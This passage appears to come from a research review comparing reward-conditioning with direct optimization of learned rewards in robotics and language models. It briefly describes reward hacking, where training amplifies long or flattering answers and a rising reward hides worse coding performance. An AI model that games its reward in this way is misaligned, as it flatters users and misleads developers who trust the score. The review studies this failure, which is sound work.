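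Robotics researchers are still developing this approach. *DistAL* (2026) uses the same positive and negative labels and sets the threshold so that 30 percent are positive. *ALIGN* (2026) trains a network to predict the label directly, without first calculating a continuous score.

For language models, optimizing a learned reward with a penalty is still a standard method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents it as the usual way to train on human preferences and warns that it can amplify errors in the reward model, including a preference for long or flattering answers. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) lists exploiting the reward among the method's documented failures. Conditioning on feedback is an active alternative, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as one of four ways to train on written comments.

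*Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses GRPO to directly maximize an existing reward model's score minus a penalty for long answers. Training on an unfiltered set of prompts made the model noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding, so a rising reward did not guarantee a better model, even with the length penalty.

A more decisive comparison would apply conditioning and direct optimization to the same deliberately flawed score and count how often each exploits the flaw. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Amin and colleagues did this.
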